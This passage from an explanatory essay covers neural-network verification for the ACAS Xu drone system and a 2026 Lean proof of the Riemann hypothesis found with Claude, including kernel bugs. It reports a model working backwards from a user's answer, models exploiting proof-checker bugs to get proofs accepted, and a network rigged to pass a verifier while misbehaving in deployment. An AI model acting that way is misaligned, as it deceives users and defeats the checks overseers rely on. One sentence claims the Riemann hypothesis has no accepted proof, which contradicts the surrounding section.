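- the intruder's heading, relative to the drone's (ψ)
- the drone's speed (v)
- the intruder's speed (u)

Each network scores five options, and the system advises the one with the lowest score. The options are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak turn to the left or right (1.5° per second), and a strong turn to the left or right (3° per second). The system chooses which of its 45 networks to use based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

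A network has 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. At two operations per parameter and one operation per second, a person could work through a single calculation in a little over seven hours. The steps behind one piece of advice are therefore not essentially opaque, but nobody can do this for every input, because distances, angles and speeds vary continuously.

Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. A grid with 1,000 values for each input would have 10¹⁵ points, and the network could still give wrong outputs for inputs between them. More generally, testing outputs alone cannot rule out every hidden behaviour, since doing so may take about as many queries as there are possible inputs, according to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026).

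### A requirement written as inequalities

Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements. One of them is that if the intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the drone, the network must not choose "clear of conflict". The situation is defined by

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v ≥ 980, u ≥ 960,

with distance in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. The intruder is within about 3.4° of straight ahead and flying in nearly the opposite direction. At these speeds the aircraft would cover the distance between them in less than a second.

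Let s₀ be the score for "clear of conflict" and s₁ to s₄ the scores for the four turns. The network violates the requirement if

s₀ ≤ s₁, s₀ ≤ s₂, s₀ ≤ s₃ and s₀ ≤ s₄.

A verification program searches for an input that satisfies both sets of inequalities. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the violation by running the network once. If it shows that no such input exists, the requirement holds for every input in the range.

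### How a finite search covers infinitely many inputs

The hidden units are ReLUs, so each is either on, passing its total through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. For any given combination of on and off units, the whole network is a linear formula.

A network with one input and two units shows how this helps. Suppose x can be any number from 0 to 3, and

h₁ = max(0, x − 1), h₂ = max(0, 2 − x), y = h₁ + h₂.

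The requirement is that y never exceeds 3. There are four patterns of on and off:

| h₁ | h₂ | Values of x | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | on | 0 to 1 | 2 − x | 2 |
| on | on | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| on | off | 2 to 3 | x − 1 | 2 |
| off | off | none | – | – |

A linear formula reaches its maximum at an end of its range, so checking the ends is enough. The largest possible y is 2, and the requirement holds for every one of the infinitely many values of x.

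With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to try. The alternative is to calculate limits that hold for all of them at once. In the example, neither unit can exceed 2, so y cannot exceed 4. This limit is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because h₁ reaches 2 only at x = 3 and h₂ reaches 2 only at x = 0.

A program can tighten the limit by splitting on one unit. If h₁ is off, x is at most 1 and y at most 2. If h₁ is on, x is at least 1, so h₂ is at most 1 and y at most 3. The requirement now follows from two cases instead of four.

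It can also keep track of how each unit depends on x. For x between 0 and 3, h₁ is at most 2x/3 and h₂ is at most 2 − 2x/3. Adding these bounds gives y ≤ 2 without any splitting.

Modern verifiers work through a large network in a similar way. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes one that encloses all possible outputs of each layer in a simple shape, adding an allowance for error wherever it replaces a bend with a straight line. These allowances build up from layer to layer, as in the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, so a verifier may return "unknown" even though the requirement holds.

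Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It first lets values in the network break the on-or-off rule, then repairs them one unit at a time. It considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when that unit has needed five repairs. Often, after it had split about a tenth of the units this way, the limits on the values determined whether each of the others was on or off.

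### What the 2017 study proved and what it found violated

Several requirements applied to many networks, so there were 171 combinations of network and requirement to check. Reluplex proved that the requirement held in 130, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on 5. The completed checks took about ten days of computing in total.

The head-on requirement held for all 42 networks it applied to, and Reluplex took an average of 11 minutes to check each one. Reluplex took 50 hours to prove that one network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away.

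Of the 36 violations, 35 were of the requirement that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. In these cases the requirement was at fault. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was later judged acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, even if that was a turn.

The other violation was a real error. With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the network should have chosen either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which the network chose neither, contradicting the original table. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

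### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that finding a violation is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as it can here by running the network on that input. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others.

The proof turns a problem already known to be NP-complete, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. In 3-SAT, one has to choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that every clause in a list comes out true. A clause combines three conditions, such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU network can evaluate this clause as

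1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

The result is 0 if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and 1 for every other choice. The network evaluates all n clauses and adds up the results. The requirement is that the total never reaches n, so a choice violates it exactly when it makes every clause true. A verifier that was fast for all networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The proof must also rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The paper's formula for this allows 0.5, but the proof is easy to repair. For x from 0 to 1, x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only at 0 and 1, so it is enough to require that a violation also make this expression zero.

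This result, like the theorems on finding circuits, concerns the worst case. The ACAS Xu networks each have 300 units, but the depth of Reluplex's nested splits stayed well below that number. The maximum depth, averaged over the networks tested for each requirement, ranged from 21 to 69.

### The state of the methods in 2026

Verification has become much faster since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs each settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time, within the limit of 116 seconds per task. The requirement held in 139 tasks and failed in 47. There were more violations than in 2017 partly because the competition checks some requirements on networks to which they did not originally apply.

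Across the main part of the competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, or 94%. It combines straight-line limits with splitting, and runs on graphics processors. Its success varied considerably with the kind of network:

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
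| Two image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

Images have no table of correct answers, so the requirement is usually that the label stays the same when the pixels change slightly. For the vision transformers, each colour value could change by up to 1/255 of its range. Some of the VGG-16 tasks allowed only one pixel to change, which helps to explain why such a large network was manageable. Transformers are hard to verify for their size because they use softmax and multiply together values that each depend on the input, so fixing which units are on and off does not make them linear.

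One program, ACT, returned "holds" for all 200 transformer tasks. This is weak evidence that it outperformed the winner, because the task designers had removed nearly all the images with easily found violations, and the competition accepts "holds" unless another program produces a counterexample. A program that always returned "holds" might have scored just as well. ACT also received ten penalties elsewhere for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

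Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in the competition, received 94 penalties for incorrect results, and the winner received one. To expose such mistakes, the organisers include 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with known answers, using a construction similar to the one in the NP-completeness proof. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received no penalties in the main part of the competition, although its developers had Anthropic's Claude Code write it over two months.

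Running the network can confirm a violation, but when a verifier reports that a requirement holds, it usually provides nothing that a simpler program could check. Ladner and colleagues name certificates that would allow such a check as a longer-term goal.

Language models can be much larger than any of these networks. DeepSeek V4 Flash has about 2,000 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and nearly four million times as many as the vision transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to prove that the next token from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change very slightly. At one size of change, the method certified 20 of 50 samples.

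Even this was not quite a proof, because the researchers chose the safety factor by testing. With a smaller factor the method certified 54%, but some of its certificates were wrong, so they doubled the calculated allowance for error. The requirement is also narrow because it covers only tiny changes to those numbers, and replacing one word with another changes them much more.

### The proof and the aircraft

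Most verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed program rounds its results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) illustrates the difference with 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 1 in exact arithmetic. A computer working in single precision gets 0, because it cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. In double precision the answer is 1. Someone could build this sum into a network as a switch, so that the network behaves well in the verifier's arithmetic and badly on the aircraft.

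The problem also occurs in ordinary trained networks. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs to one such network that contradicted a verifier's claims about it, and they found some. Reluplex also rounds during its search. It periodically checks that the accumulated error is small, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this check is not a guarantee.

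A verifier can close this gap by including rounding error in its bounds. Suppose it proves that "clear of conflict" always scores at least 0.01 worse than some turn, and that rounding changes the difference by at most 0.001. The requirement then holds for the rounded program too. This works only if the bound on rounding error covers the order of operations and the number format that the aircraft's computer uses. Solberg's proofs avoid this problem by using integer arithmetic.

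A more serious gap is that the ten requirements do not include avoiding a collision. Each concerns one piece of advice at one moment, whereas a collision depends on a sequence of advice and on how both aircraft move in between. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran analysed such sequences and found the prototype unsafe, even under the favourable assumptions of perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight. The 2017 proofs may all be correct, but together they do not prove that the system prevents collisions.

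### Requirements that nobody can write as inequalities

The requirement that aircraft not collide can at least be expressed in terms of distance, but there is no such specification for requiring a language model to be honest. Whether a statement is honest depends on what the speaker believes and what the listener will understand by it, and nobody knows how to express either as inequalities on the model's inputs and outputs.

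A requirement about language has to be greatly simplified before a verifier can handle it, as one set of tasks in the competition shows. Some chatbots must disclose that they are not human when a user asks. The designers took questions asking whether a chatbot is human, generated paraphrases, and turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A small network with about 4,000 parameters had to recognise every point in the smallest box around the paraphrases as such a question. The tasks also included medical questions put to chatbots. Of the 1,080 requirements, 418 held and 662 failed.

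A proof here means that the network recognises every question whose numbers fall inside the box. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proof does not cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers, or whether the chatbot then answers truthfully.

Some researchers nevertheless want to make proof the standard for powerful AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes combining three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Developers would have to supply this evidence for systems above some level of risk or capability. The paper argues that critical infrastructure must already meet strict safety standards, and that AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous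 if they fail.

Current models are far larger than verifiers can handle. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a co-author of the proposal, says that an AI system could write an ordinary program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, and people could deploy that program instead of the powerful network. In tests he reports, AI models succeeded at such tasks 27% of the time with the language Lean, 44% with Rust and 82% with Dafny, and he expects these figures to improve greatly.

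This is a good answer for tasks that an ordinary program can do, because the program can be small and designed for verification. It is less convincing for tasks like recognising a pedestrian or holding a conversation, where people turned to neural networks because nobody could write a satisfactory program by hand. AI systems might eventually write such programs, but success at short programming tasks is little evidence that they will.

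The world model is another weak point, since a proof for an intruder that flies straight does not cover one that turns. Relying on a model is reasonable for a drone, whose motion follows well-understood physics, and engineers do the same when they certify bridges and aircraft. But nobody has a comparable model of how millions of people will react to what a chatbot tells them.

Even with a verified program, someone still has to decide what the program should do and judge whether the formal specification expresses it, as the engineers had to do when 35 networks violated a requirement that turned out to be wrong.

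## The Riemann hypothesis proof that only machines have checked in full

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with about 1,200 hours of computer time, and nobody could read through everything the computer had done.

Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours, took the smallest of them, and derived a contradiction. For example, this map can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, one could remove that country and colour the smaller map with four colours. The three neighbours would use at most three of these, leaving one for the missing country, so the original map would not need five. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if, like this one, it can't appear in the smallest map.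 Appel and Haken drew up a list of more than 1,800 arrangements and checked by hand that the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. The computer checked that every arrangement on the list was reducible.

The Riemann hypothesis has no accepted proof, so this section's title is mistaken, but the four-color theorem was proved in 1976 with a computer checking a crucial part. *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (Thomas Tymoczko, 1979) argued that this changed what counts as a proof. Mathematicians had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that someone could go through it from beginning to end. They accepted the computer's part of this proof because they trusted the machine and its program, and whether a machine works properly is an empirical question. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem must accept that some mathematical knowledge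 is partly empirical, like knowledge in physics.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, but that a proof they cannot survey may still be a proof. On this view, Tymoczko had found something new about people's reasons for believing the theorem, but not about proof itself. Even those reasons are less new than they seem, because a reader's confidence in a proof on paper also depends on how careful people have been. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the same theorem in 1879 that was short enough for anyone to survey, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake.

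### Relying on a machine's word

The philosopher Tyler Burge defended computer proofs in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He held that people are entitled to accept what others tell them in an intelligible form, unless they have a reason to doubt it. They can have this entitlement without being able to explain its basis, like a child who learns from a teacher that there are infinitely many primes. Burge extended the entitlement to computers because an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, even if that source is only the people who designed the machine. He also denied that relying on a computer makes the resulting knowledge empirical. For example, a reader needs working eyes to follow a proof on paper, but facts about eyesight are not part of the justification for the theorem.

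Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms later applied Burge's argument to simulations. Symons and Alvarado objected in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation* (2019) that a simulation produces new content rather than simply passing on a claim, as a witness or a memory does, and that its approximations affect the result. Climate models, for example, replace processes too small to represent with simpler formulas, sometimes with settings that come from neither mathematics nor theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Symons and Alvarado concluded that everyday standards of trust are too weak for science, and that trust in a simulation should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory.

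Their objection applies at least as strongly to language models. Burge treated an intelligible message as a sign of a rational source, but training makes a language model's text fluent whether or not it is true. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote intelligibly that a cosine was about 0.8, although it had got that number by working backwards from the user's answer. A fluent proof from a language model therefore deserves little trust by default.

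The objection is weaker against a program that checks proofs by fixed rules. It is closer to Burge's example, and it can meet Symons and Alvarado's standard because people can test it, read its code and explain mathematically why its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. Mathematicians can therefore use such a program to check a proof found by a language model they don't trust.

### A proof released as computer code

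The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …,

where s is a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. The sum has a finite value only if the real part of s is above 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other values of s. As Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Clear Hurdle in Quest to Decode Primes* (2022) explains, the function equals zero at the negative even numbers, which is easy to see. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that at every other zero the real part of s is exactly ½.

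These zeros determine how regularly the primes are spread out. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard estimate, the integral of 1/ln t from 0 to x, gives 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the error of this estimate is less than (√x · ln x)/(8π) for every x above about 2,700. At one million this limit is about 550, and the actual error is 130.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with an internal version of Claude. They worked on it from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). Alpöge published a four-page note and a proof in the programming language Lean instead of a paper. The Lean proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Reading it at one line a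 minute without sleeping would take 33 years.

The code also proves a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to the zeta function and describe, for example, the primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into a difficult estimate and two better-understood deductions. The estimate limits how large certain sums over the primes can become throughout a range of numbers, such as 10,000 to 1,000,000, and it holds for ranges that start at arbitrarily large numbers. The first deduction is that no zero has a real part above ½, because such a zero would violate this limit. The second uses a symmetry of the zeta function. A zero with real part 0.4 would imply another with real part 0.6, which the first deduction rules out.

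### How the kernel checks a step

Mathematicians define a proof as a chain of logical steps. A formal proof includes every step, but the proofs mathematicians publish leave most of them out. In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues call this difference between definition and practice striking.

In Lean, each statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "natural number". A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose that h is a proof that every number divisible by 4 is even, and p is a proof that 12 is divisible by 4. Someone claims that h, applied to 12 and p, proves that 12 is even. Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs, does the following:

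1. It puts 12 into h, which gives "if 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even".
2. It works out what p proves and compares this with the condition "12 is divisible by 4".
3. Since they match, it concludes that the result proves "12 is even", and compares this with the claim.

If p had proved only that 12 is divisible by 3, the comparison in step 2 would have failed, and the kernel would have rejected the proof. A long proof consists of many such nested applications.

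People and AI models rarely write these objects out in full. They usually write short instructions that other parts of Lean use to search for the object. The search can be complicated and unreliable, because the kernel checks whatever comes out. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes this combination of a small trusted kernel and untrusted proofs as a natural fit for AI.

It also means that nobody has to inspect Claude. A correct kernel accepts only valid proofs, whether the model found them by insight or after thousands of failed attempts.

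### The checks on the Riemann proof

Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians usually take months to check a proof of this importance. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified this one in a day. Human experts review Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the library at 2.5 million lines, about a seventh of the length of Alpöge's code.

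*黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code without finding an error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his checks. He and others also used separate programs that do the kernel's job. Head Topics gives the running times, and ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* lists some of the less common checkers.

| Checker | How it differs | Result |
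|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | The standard version | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Written in Rust | Accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes |
| con-leche | Has a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof | Accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes |
| lean4lean | Written in Lean itself | Accepted all the files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
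| Tenet | Written in C# | Accepted the whole proof |

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the organisations' joint statement, which also names con-ron, another checker with a proof of its own soundness. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some extra checks, including a second run of the standard kernel on the exported proof, were still in progress on 22 November.

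### What the computer has proved

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement is the theorem they wanted. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, illustrates the problem on his blog in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem can seem to amount to this:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

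In Lean, however, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, although Lean accepts it as well-formed.

This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone wrote that for every n ≥ 3 there are *some* positive numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Setting a = b = c = 1 proves this immediately, since 1 + 1 ≠ 1. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, even though it does not establish Fermat's Last Theorem.

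The Riemann hypothesis proof is well protected against the risk of proving the wrong statement. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen an easier one. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½. Loeffler and Stoll also used the definitions behind it to prove a known theorem about primes, which would have been unlikely to work if the definitions were badly wrong. Two comparison programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the statement in Mathlib.

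Some formal statements are much harder to check. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable evidence, because leaving a group off the list would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but it is weaker evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

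In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code leaves out the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from section 5. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the conjecture itself, but readers may see the Lean code and assume that it proves the result in the title.

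People also have to compile the code, which can be difficult. In September Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, producing 13 million lines in 11 days. Hales notes that formalising the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about packing spheres, took about 20 years of human work. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat code, his computer ran out of memory, and he was able to confirm that it compiled only after the company lent him a 96-core machine. He had put the code in a sandbox because compiling it can run commands that could in theory delete his files. The people who checked the Riemann proof reduced this risk by exporting the finished proof as plain data, which proof checkers can read without running the original code.

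Lastly, a proof may assume what it ought to prove. Lean code still compiles when authors leave gaps or add their own axioms. Sutherland found no such additions in Alpöge's proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms, but Axiom's extension of the method to a wider class of functions assumes three published theorems. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* notes that someone still has to check that the formal versions of those theorems match the published ones.

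Whether a formal statement matches the original question can also be a matter of judgment. OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that another of OpenAI's models wrote the accompanying Lean proof in 17 hours. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that outsiders ran the proof through checkers they had built themselves. The same article mentions a debate about whether the proof answers the original question, which no checker could settle. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result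 in November.

### A false disproof that Lean accepted

The Collatz conjecture concerns a rule that halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Applying the rule repeatedly, starting from 6, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof. Both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted it. Lawrence Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, recounts in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that the disproof was wrong and relied on a bug in Lean's kernel.

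Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", Lean's name for a statement that can never be true. A kernel that accepts such a proof will accept a proof of any statement. If someone can prove both A and not-A, then "A or B" follows from A, and combining that with not-A gives B, whatever B is. Until the repair, someone could have used the bug to get a proof of the Riemann hypothesis accepted just as well as a disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

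De Moura's postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains that the kernel had skipped a check on part of certain complicated definitions. The mistake was in the program, not in the logic it implements. Nanoda did make this check, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug, and the disproof happened to trigger both bugs. The nanoda bug had been reported and fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

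Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) recommends that anyone who might receive a deliberately deceptive proof also update nanoda.

The case qualifies the claim that nobody needs to inspect the model. A mathematician who makes an honest mistake is unlikely to hit a gap in the kernel, let alone gaps in two kernels at once. A model that tries many approaches and was rewarded in training for getting proofs accepted might find such gaps without anyone intending it, so more capable models need better checkers.

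More bugs emerged in August, some with the help of OpenAI's internal models. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of these bugs, while lean4lean apparently would not have. In July, lean4lean had shared the kernel's bug because its developers had copied that part of the design, while nanoda had not.

### Who checks the checker?

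If people trust the proof because a program checked it, they seem to need a reason to trust the program. Another program could check the first, but then they would need a reason to trust that one too.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reply that programmers have written the kernel several times in different languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Suppose each of three checkers has a 1% chance of accepting a particular false proof. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three accept it is 0.01³, or one in a million. But if there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake they all share, adding more similar checkers can't bring the total below one in a thousand. The bugs of July and August suggest that shared mistakes are a real possibility.

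Understanding AI argues that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. That is nearly right if the formal statement is correct, but the proof would also have to trigger a bug in every checker. The checks took place after the repairs of July and August, and two of the checkers have proofs of their own soundness. Researchers have since rewritten almost all of the proof, and a proof that relied on an obscure bug would probably not have survived this.

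The proofs of soundness do not end the regress, because a program had to check them too. They also need further assumptions, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system as strong as Lean's can prove its own consistency. Hales cites work by Benjamin Werner showing that a close relative of Lean's logic can be translated into ordinary set theory plus some axioms about very large infinite sets. A mathematician who already accepts those axioms takes on little further risk by accepting Lean's logic.

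The better reply is that each stage leaves less to take on trust. Nobody can read 17 million lines, but a person can read the code of a small kernel, and many people have reasons to look for bugs in it. The same kernel can be used for every theorem, so testing it for Fermat's Last Theorem also gives more reason to trust it on the Riemann hypothesis. Some empirical trust remains, as Tymoczko thought, because the computers have to work properly. But anyone who demands that the regress end completely would also have to reject proofs that people check, because checking a referee's reasoning takes further reasoning, which would itself need checking.

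Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean but regards doing so as an appeal to authority. He prefers a standard by which he does not *know* that a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. This seems too strict as a standard for knowledge, since mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have never read. It is more plausible as a standard for understanding.

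### Correct but not yet understood

Mathematicians disagree about the value of a proof that nobody understands. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard of Oxford was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying". Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Hales, however, values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability, and for that purpose a formal proof is better than an ordinary one. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* lists both certainty and understanding among the things that proofs provide.

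People working on a proof try approaches that fail, learn why, and find out which steps matter. The mathematician Terence Tao calls the insight they gain the proof's "penumbra". A machine's proof can be correct without giving anyone this insight. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* describes a lecture in which Tao divided mathematical work into finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, absorbing it as a community, and making it part of theory and teaching. He thinks AI and Lean speed up the first two but cannot do the rest alone.

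The original Riemann code was especially hard to learn from. Only one of its files contained comments, according to ITHome, and only 6.6% of the proof belonged to the final argument. The rest developed the mathematics that this argument needs, much of which had never been in Lean's library. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages but later admitted that the figure was a joke.

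The length of a proof's first version can be a poor guide to how difficult its ideas are. One of OpenAI's October papers took 49 pages to prove the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Within weeks, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise the argument in half a page. He also called OpenAI's papers on the subject horribly written. A half-page summary relies on specialist knowledge, so it would not help everyone, but it lets experts see at once which idea the proof depends on.

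Alpöge's proof has become shorter too. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a readable version of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Deleting unused code had removed only around 8%. Sernau instead expanded the definitions into one long argument, looked for simplifications across the whole argument, and compressed it again, replacing some parts with new arguments. At one line a minute, a person could read the compact version in about five months of eight-hour days.

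According to Superinteressante, shortening a proof requires understanding it. If so, the understanding doesn't have to be human, because Claude wrote all the code for both versions, and Sernau said when they came out that no mathematician had read the proof through.

People have made faster progress with explanations. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote a guide with the help of several AI models. Its second version, from 22 November, had 265 pages, and a central step still depended on 13 assumptions it did not prove. He has since described the basic argument in 15 steps. Two other accounts, also written largely with AI, have 1,155 and 1,687 pages. Root.cz reported in early December that no person had independently reviewed any of this in full. Siniša Slijepčević and colleagues in Zagreb used their own AI system to turn the code into an article with a clearer logical structure,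 according to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*.

On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which according to MeteoWeb presents the central mechanism without the computational detail. A specialist can check a note this short, but doing so does not verify everything it relies on.

How much the missing understanding matters depends on what someone wants to do with the proof. A mathematician whose theorem assumes the Riemann hypothesis can now drop that assumption without knowing why the hypothesis holds, but someone who wants to adapt the method to another problem needs to know which ideas made it work.

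A proof written entirely by a person may also follow. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page manuscript became public, with a quite different approach to the generalised hypothesis. Masullo says it is not ready for submission. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, spent months examining it and considers it credible, but many experts are waiting because Masullo's earlier attempt failed. Members of the Lean community have begun to discuss how to translate the manuscript into code that a computer can check.

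## Mammogram reading by an unexplained model, tested in a randomised trial

Unlike a proof, which a program can check, a reading of a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) can be checked only by a biopsy or by what happens to the woman over the next few years. Researchers in Sweden therefore compared outcomes for about 106,000 women in the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial. For half of the women, radiologists had help from a neural network.

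The model was Transpara 1.7.0, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes it as software based on deep convolutional networks, which detect patterns in small patches of an image and combine them layer by layer. Nobody can fully explain how it tells a tumour from healthy tissue. The company also keeps its code secret, so Transpara is opaque for two of Burrell's reasons.

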